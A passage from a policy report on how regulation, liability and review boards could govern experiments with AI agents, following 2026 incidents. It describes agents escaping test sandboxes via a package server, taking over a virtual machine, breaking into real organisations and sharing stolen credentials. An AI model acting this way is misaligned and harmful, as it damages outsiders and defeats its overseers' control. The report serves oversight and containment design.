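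Another condition is that people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. An employer can ignore a ranking, but an agent acts directly on other computers, and nobody can reverse the copying of a customer database. A comparable rule for agents on live systems would have to limit them to reversible actions or require a person to approve any irreversible ones.

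If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and deal with the danger immediately, or else suspend or end the test. Authorities can also inspect without warning. A serious incident is one that leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

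Theft of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights. The malicious code that an AISI agent submitted to an open-source project probably would not, because the maintainer rejected it. This duty is narrower than the one in NIH's draft biosafety policy, under which the failure of a single barrier can be an incident.

The consent rules have much the same gap as the Common Rule. They protect "subjects", whom the Act defines as natural persons who participate in the test. Hugging Face is a company and the maintainer did not participate in the test, so neither was a subject. An authority reviewing a testing plan could still ask about outsiders, but Article 60 does not require it to.

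The European Commission's *Recital 141* page explains that the rules are meant to speed up the development of high-risk systems. They let companies test these systems before meeting all of the Act's requirements, on the condition that the companies follow the safeguards. An ethics board for agent experiments would start from the opposite concern, that researchers can already run the tests without asking anybody.

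### Which of these rules apply now

Under *Article 113*, the Act was originally due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, with some chapters applying earlier or later. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July and postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

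Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter, which the amendments did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, also lists the testing rules as in force from 2 August 2026. On paper, a company therefore needs an authority's approval to test its hiring software on real applicants in early 2027, but it could start selling similar software then without yet having to meet the main high-risk requirements.

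OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face, all four of Anthropic's incidents and AISI's incident took place before 2 August 2026. Article 60 was not yet in force, so none of the testers can have broken it. The research exemption and its exception had applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026.

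### The 2026 tests under the Act's definition

If similar tests took place today, they would still be unlikely to count as testing in real-world conditions.

| Part of the definition | OpenAI, July | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside a laboratory or simulation | Not planned; agents broke out | Not planned; the connection was open by mistake | Partly planned; simulated targets, but open internet |
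| For the system's intended purpose | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| To check that the system meets the Act | No; to measure hacking ability | No; to measure hacking ability | No; to compare two test networks |

The definition describes what testers set out to do, so an accidental connection probably does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. Even if the simulation ends once an agent reaches a stranger's server, whatever the tester intended, the test would still not meet the other two parts of the definition. OpenAI's research model may not have had an intended purpose in the Act's sense, since the company never planned to release it.

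A drawback of this reading is that a company has a stronger claim to the exemption the less it knows about its own network. The broader reading would let regulators act after an escape, but it would not lead to prior review either. Anthropic and Irregular thought their tests were offline, so they would have learned only after the break-ins that they needed approval.

Article 60 covers AI systems with particular high-risk uses, so testing a general-purpose model does not by itself bring the model under the article. A model that ranks job applicants could be part of such a system, and an agent is probably a system too, because it is a model with tools and software around it. But the listed uses do not include breaking into computers or researching medical spending, the task that led an OpenAI agent into Australia's Medicare portal. A test of that kind could fall outside the research exemption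 and still not need anyone's approval.

AISI would also be a poor fit for Article 60 because the article is addressed to providers, which develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. AISI was testing other organisations' models for the British government, outside the EU.

The Act also sets separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who must evaluate their models and then identify and reduce risks to society. Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western AI companies other than Meta have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. These duties give developers a reason to run hacking tests, but the Act does not require anyone to approve the tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release, so the duties may not apply to a new model when its developer knows least about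 it.

### The Commission's inquiries

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily given documents to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

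The Commission also wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. A company that has broken the rules can face a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales.

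Some lawyers think the incidents lie outside the Act because they happened during testing. The wording supports them, since the exemption covers "testing" and the accidental escape of an agent does not fit the definition of real-world testing. The Commission has two possible answers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission has also told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that using a model internally, including in tests like these, might amount to placing it on the market. It plans to decide case by case.

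The second answer is hard to reconcile with the definitions. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Putting a system into service can include a company's own use, but only in the EU and for the system's intended purpose. A hacking test on servers in the United States seems to meet neither definition. The case for the second answer is stronger if employees in Europe already use the model in their daily work. The first answer avoids this problem if the company already sells a powerful model in Europe, because its duty to manage that model's risks continues when staff run another test on it.

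Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption covers models that escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that nobody can read the Act as "creating a regulatory black hole" once an agent starts operating in the real world. This is a good argument about what the law should achieve, but the Act's text only partly supports it.

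There is disagreement about how much the AI Office could do even if it won. The Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and fine one that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, somewhat understated these powers when he told MLex that the office cannot restrict a model's access to the European market and that fines are its strongest power. Companies must also answer the Commission's questions. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own", and that being based in the United States does not put a company out of reach.

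All of these powers work after the fact, although a question from the AI Office about how a company checks that its experiments are isolated could still give the company a reason to start checking before the next one. To require approval in advance, EU legislators would have to write a rule for experiments with capable agents, based on what those agents can reach. Classifying every escape as real-world testing after it happens would not create that requirement.

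### The White House accord

American companies are under no comparable law, but on 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before there are agreed standards to audit against.

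The accord covers companies that rules tied to federal grants would largely miss. An outside auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was running its most dangerous evaluations without monitors it used elsewhere, or asked Anthropic for proof that its test machines were offline. But auditors usually check whether a company follows its controls across many projects. They do not normally approve each experiment, and they are paid by the company they examine. A safety team inside the company is also a weak check if executives can overrule it, as they can OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

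### When the intruder is an agent

Laws against hacking apply to researchers too, but they usually require intent. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. An agent cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to show that the people running it, or their company, intended the access. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack the targets in *ExploitGym* but not Hugging Face.

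The earlier warnings make OpenAI look more careless, but carelessness is not enough for the basic offence. Recklessness matters elsewhere in the statute, where it concerns the damage that follows an intentional intrusion. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. AISI chose to open the internet connection, but nothing suggests that its staff knew an agent would target a real open-source project.

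A researcher who tells an agent to break into a stranger's server is in a much worse position, because the agent is then a tool like any other hacking software. Someone who watches an agent enter a stranger's system and lets it continue is quite possibly in the same position, because they know what is happening and can stop it. Staff therefore have a strong legal reason to end a run as soon as they see an intrusion, but a cautious company also has a legal reason not to monitor its agents too closely.

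Researchers sometimes rely on a 2022 US Justice Department policy that directs prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy protects people who look for flaws in ways designed to avoid harm. It fits an agent attacking software on the tester's own machines, but not one that steals credentials from a company to learn how a scorer works.

### Who pays for the damage

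A victim can sue even if no prosecutor brings a case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims, typically where losses reach $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion counts toward that amount. Hugging Face rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, so it could probably pass that threshold easily. But it would still have to prove a violation, which again depends on intent. The statute also bars claims for negligent software design.

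Ordinary negligence law is more promising because it does not require intent. The victim has to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the loss. OpenAI's decision to continue after the alert on 27 June would be useful evidence of carelessness, as would AISI's admission that it had not revisited an old judgement about internet access. The victim's main difficulty may be that American and English courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and a week of engineers' time may count as one. If the tester is also the victim's customer, a claim for breach of contract might avoid this problem.

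Courts may soon have to deal with some of these questions. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, lists a Hugging Face lawsuit among events involving OpenAI's agents.

European law does not make it easier for outsiders to get compensation. Article 60 makes providers liable for damage during real-world tests, but only under existing liability rules. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require proof of fault. But it compensates only individuals, and covers only products that have reached the market or gone into service. A company hacked by a purely experimental model would therefore have to rely on other law.

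Liability could still influence experiments before they start. A company that expects to pay for the damage from a break-in has a reason to spend money on containment. If an outsider had read and dated the protocol, a court could use it to see which dangers the company had considered. A board's approval would not, and should not, settle whether the company had been careful, because the board may have relied on a false statement about the network.

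Victims also need to know what happened before they can sue. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins, so they would have needed Anthropic to tell them who was responsible.

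## Committees already designed for AI research

Neither European nor American law would have required OpenAI to get approval for its July evaluation, but several people have worked out how a committee could review AI research. Jordan, then a scholar of public administration at Virginia Tech, published a detailed blueprint in 2019 with the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Stanford University has run a review since 2020 and ties it to grant money. Both designs predate the agents that broke into companies in 2026, and neither was meant for a company testing its own model at its own expense.

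### A committee modelled on biosafety review

Jordan's committee would decide how much harm a project might do to people, animals, the natural environment or national security. Unlike an IRB, it could consider harm to people who are not research subjects, such as Hugging Face's staff. It would not judge whether AI research is worthwhile in general, or criticise a project's methods. The limit on criticising methods suits agent experiments poorly, because a flaw in the method, such as an impossible task, can also be a safety risk.

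The blueprint borrows from all three kinds of American committee, but its main model is the biosafety committee (IBC). Jordan reasons that IBCs handle the research with the most scientific uncertainty, and that uncertainty is also the problem in AI. IBCs also work from fixed categories of experiment, whereas IRBs define risk more vaguely, so their demands can vary widely. Jordan would also adopt a short statement of principles, like the IRBs' *Belmont Report*, and give AI experts the role that veterinarians have on animal committees, with real power over decisions.

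Each committee in Jordan's design would have at least seven members, including one or more from outside the institution. As AI becomes more capable, one member would speak for the AI. A federal committee would review the riskiest projects. Jordan modeled this federal committee on NIH's national advisory committee, although NIH had ended that committee's reviews of individual projects six months earlier.

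The tiers follow the NIH Guidelines closely:

| Needed before the work starts | Example |
|---|---|
| Local and federal review | Deploying a system without reliable ways to correct it or switch it off |
| Local review and federal advice, including on containment | Deploying a self-correcting system in a loosely controlled network |
| Local and IRB or IACUC approval, with federal advice | A pilot study with healthy volunteers |
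| Local approval | A proof-of-concept test with no direct contact with people or animals |
| Notice to the local committee | Reverse-engineering an existing system when the outcome is uncertain |
| Nothing | Buying a commercial AI system to study its characteristics |

AISI's July test might have fallen in the second tier, because its agents had open internet access and could change their approach when something failed. OpenAI's test is harder to place. The tier also depends on a project's risk group, and Jordan's four groups mostly measure how far a system interferes with people's ability to make decisions. Autocorrect that weakens people's grammar is in group 2 and a superintelligence that copies itself beyond human control is in group 4, but none of the examples is an agent that breaks into servers. OpenAI could have argued for group 2, and its own committee's approval would then probably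 have been enough.

A separate rule might have sent the test up to the federal committee. Jordan wants research with possible military uses or a high potential for misuse to go there where possible, and a model that can attack networks arguably qualifies. However, the exemption in the bottom row could let an outside laboratory skip review when it tests a model already on sale, even with its safeguards off.

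The protocol form would cover network access and cybersecurity. OpenAI would have had to describe its package server, which would have given a reviewer something specific to question. The form would not have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

Jordan also proposes a public register of projects, like those for clinical trials, and notes that drug companies already register trials while protecting trade secrets. In July, a register showing who was running hacking tests would have given Hugging Face a short list of laboratories to call.

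None of this would bind OpenAI without a new law. Jordan thinks Congress would have to authorise the federal committee, and cites the Animal Welfare Act as an example of the authority needed. The Act is a better precedent for AI companies than the Common Rule because its application does not depend on federal funding.

### Stanford's condition on grants

The founders of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) had no law to rely on, so they used researchers' applications for internal funding, which one founder calls "one point of leverage" in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI's Negative Impact*. HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, agreed to withhold its grants until applicants had completed the review.

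Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal. It describes the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explains how the research design will reduce them. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely. The ESR responded by requiring specific countermeasures. A board for agent experiments would need this rule too, because a team that trusts its sandbox would be tempted to make the same argument.

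HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the ESR. At least two academics read each proposal, one from the broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, but applicants never see the score. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which teams must reply. A chair works with those teams on a better plan, and the ESR sends a recommendation to HAI, which makes the final decision. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

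One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and the panel asked how the design would address the risk of surveillance by employers or governments. The researchers eventually promised to explain their privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although an employer could ignore the papers and use the sensors to spy on staff.

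### What the ESR's first evaluation found

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (39% of the total) for further discussion. Three seed proposals went through more than one round. The ESR eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed without further discussion would do so only if required. Some 58% thought the ESR had influenced their project's design, but with so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%.

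The interviews suggest that the review had a more modest effect. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change, including one who reorganised the project around privacy. Six expected the review to shape work that had barely started. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had missed, but they offered specific ways to reduce a risk in only six. Several researchers wanted more help, and one complained that the ESR had not helped them decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

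The evaluation had no comparison group and didn't measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and some researchers had applied partly because of the ESR. The people who designed the ESR also wrote the evaluation, although they brought in outsiders for the interviews. The evaluation is decent evidence that academics will tolerate such a review and that some change their plans because of it, but nobody measured whether those changes prevented any harm.

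### How the ESR has grown

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Its statement template now prompts researchers to consider questions such as what could go wrong if a tool malfunctions in use. If a team cannot reduce a risk enough, the ESR explains its objection to the researchers and informs the funder. The panel has found a risk of bias in 80% of HAI projects and a risk of deliberate misuse in 61%.

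A project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic shows how the ESR handles dangerous abilities. The researchers realised that someone could use their tool to find poisons, and offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor its actual use. The panel wanted them to do more, so they consulted officials, companies and other scientists. They found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR, which then developed a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

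The ESR is still a condition of HAI funding. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000, requires a one-page statement and lists the ESR's recommendation among the selection criteria. The Stanford Daily reports that the ESR team has also begun expanding into other areas of engineering and technology. The European Union also tied funding to ethics review, on a much larger scale, in Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure, and outside experts screened many of them.

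Withholding money before a project begins also avoids a weakness of conference review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) followed papers that were resubmitted after reviewers had flagged them on ethical grounds. Authors had a reason to make concessions while the reviewers could still affect the decision. After a rejection, those reviewers lost their influence, and the next ones might never raise the concern. The ESR's leverage also weakens once the grant is paid, because it then looks at the project only through the annual report, and an agent experiment can go wrong and finish long before that report.

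The ESR would have been a poor fit for OpenAI's evaluation even if OpenAI had been a Stanford laboratory. It mostly covers what happens when people use a finished technology, and it leaves research participants to the IRB. A panel could treat a break-in during the research as a risk to society, but the statement does not have to cover network settings, run limits or a way to stop the agents.

### Reviewing models used inside companies

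Several newer proposals concern AI work that stays inside a company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that most legal duties begin when a company releases a system, so governments and the public can see little of what happens before then. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives a detailed procedure for deciding whether a company's own staff may use a powerful new model.

A team of employees would test the model, apply any safeguards the results show are needed and report to an independent board. The board could ask for more tests or consult outside experts. It would then decide whether the model could be used internally, by whom and for what purposes. Its members could be outside experts appointed by the company or, for models that affect national security, government officials. *AI Behind Closed Doors* acknowledges that an outside board may fail if others can overrule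 or disband it.

Under this order of events, the board would not have reviewed OpenAI's evaluation beforehand, because employees run the dangerous tests first and the board sees only the results. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework already covered important agents deployed only inside the company, but testing an agent does not count as deploying it. To oversee the riskiest tests, the board would need to approve the plans for them as well as the later use of the model.

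*AI Behind Closed Doors* also proposes giving the public only an outline of these arrangements, partly to avoid encouraging a race between developers, and sharing the details with staff and selected government agencies. That is a reasonable way to protect sensitive information about capabilities, but a company in Hugging Face's position would learn nothing that helped it identify an intruder.

### Authorising each test

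Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, starts from the year's break-ins and comes closest to offering a procedure for the July evaluation. Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, it covers tests that Irregular ran on Google's Gemini in May. The test environment was supposed to be closed but had internet access, and Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations. It guessed a password in one case and used publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Google says that Gemini stopped each time and that the organisations have been told, but it has not published a technical report.

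Raftari's plan requires four people to accept named duties before a high-risk test can start. One is responsible for the programme at the model's developer and another for the test environment. A security lead checks containment and can stop the run, and an incident lead handles notices and repairs. The four sign a record of the model version, targets, tools, credentials, network routes, time limit and conditions for stopping. They also check for themselves that the stated boundary holds, which could have exposed the open connection at Irregular.

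During the run, software outside the agent's control would check each proposed action against four conditions:

- the action is of a permitted kind;
- its target is on an approved list;
- its estimated risk is below a set limit;
- the authorisation is still valid.

The software would score each condition 1 or 0 and multiply the scores, so a single 0 would block the action. It would have blocked an attack on Hugging Face because of the target alone, if the agents could not take over the software. A restart after an incident would require a supervised attempt to break the new controls and evidence that the team had fixed the cause. OpenAI's restart on 7 July would not have met that standard.

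Raftari also suggests scoring six parts of the defences, including the network, monitoring and response, from 0 to 1. The overall score could be the lowest of the six, or their product if the parts fail independently. Six scores of 0.9 give 0.9 by the first method and 0.53 by the second. The parts don't fail independently when several controls depend on one server, as at OpenAI. Raftari proposes experiments to test the framework but has no results yet, so a board should not treat such a score as a measured probability of safety.

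The plan specifies who decides and what they need to know, but the four people can all work for the developer or its contractor. Outside organisations become involved only after something has gone wrong. Raftari recognises that signatures can become a formality, and suggests slipping unsafe proposals into the queue to see whether reviewers reject them.

Other recent proposals are narrower. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) recommends that IRBs and remote-controlled laboratories require logged human authorisation for any physical experiment an AI initiates and any irreversible intervention. That could work for actions an agent requests, but an agent that has escaped will not request authorisation. Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template for registering agent experiments in advance, so that researchers cannot quietly change models or prompts until they get the result they want. The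 template is meant to make findings credible, but a reviewer concerned with side effects needs many of the same details. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) match the level of review for a healthcare AI project to its maturity and potential effect on people, but their main concern is still human subjects.

### Why a company would comply

Stanford's method would not have applied to OpenAI's evaluation, because OpenAI did not need a grant for it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie review to something else their researchers need, such as permission to hire. Computing time would work better for agent tests. A company could set its systems to block a large hacking evaluation until a reviewer had approved the protocol, so a team in a hurry could not run it without review. Executives could still remove the requirement whenever it became inconvenient.

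Contracts offer some outside pressure. Raftari wants agreements between developers and testers to require checks before each run, ban real targets unless explicitly approved and set deadlines for reporting incidents. Such terms would have helped with Irregular's environments, but OpenAI ran its July test itself, so no outside tester could hold it to them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that governments could reward cooperation with energy, security support or licences, though a company that already had enough of these could decline.

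After the July break-in, the consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Congressional Open Letter 7.29.26* (2026) that companies run such tests without legally enforceable standards for containment or independent oversight. American aviation law shows how a requirement could work without depending on grants. *AI Behind Closed Doors* explains that a manufacturer must get an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before testing a new kind of aircraft. The manufacturer has to say roughly how many flights it needs and where they will take place, and provide any information the agency needs to protect the public. The aircraft must then stay within the designated area and away from densely populated places.

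## Which agent experiments would need review, and under what containment

An agent that gets online can reach almost any company with a server, so a reviewer can't check in advance who an experiment might affect, the way the Federal Aviation Administration can check on a map who lives under a proposed test flight. But many agent experiments have no access to live systems, and a board that read every protocol with equal care would have little time for the dangerous ones. The board would need to sort the protocols first, using facts that testers can establish before the first run.

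### Five questions about the setup

The 2026 incidents and the earlier studies of Linux developers and Reddit users suggest five things to ask:

1. What could the agent reach if one barrier failed?
2. Which safeguards are off?
3. How capable is the model?
4. Could anyone undo the effects?
5. Would the agent contact people who have not agreed to take part?

An agent's reach matters most, because even a highly skilled agent cannot damage other people's systems if it cannot get to them. Reviewers need to ask what the agent could reach if a barrier failed, because protocols usually describe what happens when everything works. They also need to count the barriers carefully. According to OpenAI, an agent took control of the virtual machine (a software imitation of a whole computer) around its sandbox on 9 July and tried to reach the internet. The company's network controls blocked the attempt,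 so the agent went out through the package server, which those controls allowed it to use. OpenAI had several layers of protection, but an agent that could break the package server didn't need to defeat the others.

A board should assess an agent's safeguards and capability together, because switching off the filters on a weak model changes little, while a strong model without them can attack well-defended companies. An agent counts as high-risk here if it might be able to break into a defended system and its safeguards are off, reduced or untested. Testers often run an evaluation because they don't know how capable a model is, so a board should assume that a new model is at least as capable as the strongest one already tested.

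Researchers can rarely undo all of an experiment's effects. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left on the site and to notify the users the agent had dealt with, but they could not unsend its messages. Contact with outsiders can matter even when nothing breaks, as it did for the people who received AI Village's thank-you emails.

### Four classes

The four classes below are illustrative, and no regulator or company has adopted them. Like the biosafety rules, they rate the agent separately from its containment.

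| Class | Agent and reach | Example | Required containment | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary agent; one failure exposes no live system | A released model answers invented customers on an offline machine | A standard container with no network access | None |
| 2 | High-risk agent; one failure exposes no live system | *ExploitGym*, with all the software packages copied in beforehand | A virtual machine, two separate network barriers, no shared service with a route online, an escape test and live monitoring | One reviewer from outside the team, who checks the test results |
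| 3 | Ordinary agent; it can reach live systems directly or after one failure | A released model compares prices on ten shopping sites without buying anything | A list of permitted sites that the agent cannot change, short-lived passwords, a limit on actions and live monitoring | The organisation's own board |
| 4 | High-risk agent; it can reach live systems directly or after one failure | AISI's July hacking test | The class 3 limits, a virtual machine, a person's approval for each irreversible action and staff on call who can stop every run | A board outside the organisation |

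An experiment would move from class 3 to class 4 if it could cause serious, irreversible harm, or if the agent would deceive people who had not agreed to take part. The Reddit study would therefore fall in class 4, and it would still need review as research on people. AI Village's emails would fall in class 3. A board could let one member decide minor cases like this, as animal committees do.

A team that is unsure which class its experiment belongs in should choose the higher one. It can then redesign the experiment to qualify for a lower class, for example by copying the required software into the sandbox instead of letting the agent download it. This gives researchers a reason to improve containment before they ask for approval.

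### Guidance behind the containment column

The requirements for classes 2 to 4 draw on published guidance from testers and governments. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from August 2025, describes free software for isolating agents and a method for choosing how much isolation a test needs. AISI separately considers the tools an agent can use, how well the sandbox protects its host machine, and which other systems the agent can contact over the network. More capable models and higher stakes call for tighter isolation, and the toolkit includes virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

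These distinctions help explain how AISI could have an incident a year after publishing sensible guidance. In July, its agents ran in well-protected virtual machines with an open network, and AISI found that none tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems. A board that asked only how strong the sandbox was would have been reassured. The toolkit also leaves senior managers and technical leads to choose the isolation case by case. That suits varied research, but testers can keep using the isolation chosen for one model after they have moved on to a stronger one.

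The two network barriers in class 2 follow OpenAI's design after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another, independent set across the wider computing cluster. It prohibits direct and indirect routes from these agents to the internet, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services they can still use. This goes further than the repairs of early July, which limited the requests agents could make to the package server but left the server able to reach the internet.

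Two barriers may still not be enough. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new defences. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. A class 2 reviewer should therefore ask for the results of an escape attempt by a model at least as strong as the one in the experiment. A barrier that this model defeats should not count until someone has repaired and retested it.

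Some security experts would go further and say that the models with the strongest hacking skills may need air-gapped testing, in an environment cut off from every other network (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). A developer could do this by running the model inside the closed network, but it would be much harder for an outside tester who has access to the model only over the internet. AISI's toolkit partly addresses this problem by keeping the model and the test software outside the sandbox and sending commands into it, so the sandbox doesn't need its own connection to the model. However, AISI acknowledges that an agent might attack the test software through data sent back from the sandbox. Class 2 does not require an air gap, but the escape test should include an attack on this software.

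For experiments that do reach live systems, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, gives useful advice in *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, using short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. So although every protocol should tell the agent to stay within scope, a board should not count that instruction as a barrier.

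None of this guidance requires anyone to seek approval. AISI is working with developers on shared practices, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not trying to mandate requirements, so another body would have to make the classes binding.

### Testing the classes on the 2026 evaluations

The classes work badly if a board accepts the protocol's description of an experiment without checking it. All three evaluations used high-risk agents, so the class of each depends on what its agents could reach.

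| Evaluation | Access in the plan | Class on paper | Reach if one barrier failed | Class by reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct internet access | 2 | The internet, through the package server | 4 |
| Anthropic and Irregular | No internet access | 2 | The internet, even without a failure | 4 |
| AISI | Open internet access | 4 | The internet, even without a failure | 4 |

The evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic would have looked sealed in their written plans and needed only one reviewer. AISI's would have gone to an outside board because the institute knew its connection was open and would have disclosed it. A board that trusted the plans would have given the least scrutiny to the evaluation that led to the worst intrusion.

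In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) still accurately described the evaluation as having no direct internet access. If a form had asked only whether the agents had internet access, the team could honestly have answered no. Asking what the package server connected to would have revealed the indirect internet connection, and the evaluation would have moved to class 4.

That question would not have helped with Anthropic's evaluation, where the setup differed from its description and only a test of the network could have exposed the open connection. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found several other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

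A high-risk agent should therefore start in class 4 and move to class 2 only if the team proves that the agent is isolated. Otherwise, a team that never examined its network would face less review than one that did. OpenAI notes that security gaps can come from several apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks, so testers should repeat the isolation check before every evaluation, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do.

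The class also has to change when the evidence changes. By 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using the package server to reach other machines. From then on, the server should not have counted as a barrier, and the evaluation would have been in class 4 even if its original approval had put it in class 2. OpenAI would have needed to stop and get outside approval before the restart on 7 July. The repairs made before then would not have returned the evaluation to class 2, because the package server still had a route to the internet.

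A new model can have the same effect without any warning, since it may get past a barrier that stopped its predecessor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends reassessment after "material changes in model performance". The advice is for government agencies that buy AI systems, but it would suit a review board equally well.

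An experiment's class should depend on the agent's reach, not the subject of its task. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete, with links to files it could not open because it had no internet access. The agent tried to use the package server to get out. A committee that looked only at hacking evaluations would not have reviewed a spreadsheet task run during training. The agent's reach would have put the task in class 4, along with the medical spending task that led to the Medicare breach.

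This could fill class 4 with more routine training work than any outside board could read. Developers can avoid that by disconnecting training from the internet. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI will no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training. If the isolation passes its tests, the same work moves down to class 2.

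### Why the board should review protocols

Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Nobody would convene a committee for one run at those odds, but testers often start thousands. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one break-in in 10,000 runs would be:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 35%

At 1,000 runs it would be about 4%, and at 100,000 nearly 99%.

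Real runs in the same evaluation are not independent, because they usually share a model, a prompt and a network. Four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same scenario and the same real company. An open connection exposes every run in a protocol, and closing it may protect them all.

Suppose, for example, that one protocol in 100 has an open connection, and that break-ins happen only through that connection, in one run out of 235. The average is still about one in 23,500. A protocol with 10,000 runs would now have only about a 1% chance of any break-in, but one with the open connection would have about 43 break-ins. A reviewer who found the connection beforehand could prevent them all with one change, while someone who examined the runs individually would find the same fault repeatedly, after it had already exposed outsiders.

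Agents can also make later runs more dangerous. OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials on their message board, and one of AISI's agents left instructions that helped later agents reuse its accounts. After the first success, the average from earlier runs is a poor predictor of the next one. So the 35% figure shows how quickly small risks add up, but a board should not use it to forecast the risk of a particular protocol.

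A board also shouldn't exempt an experiment because it has few runs. Unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts, occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs. At that rate, there would be a 57% chance of at least one such action in ten runs, again assuming the runs are independent.

An approved protocol should name one model version, one set of network settings and a maximum number of runs. It could cover hundreds of similar tasks to keep the number of applications manageable. The approval must include network settings because OpenAI had different network rules for different kinds of work on the same research system. Approval for an offline task should not carry over to one that uses a browser.

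### Realism and containment

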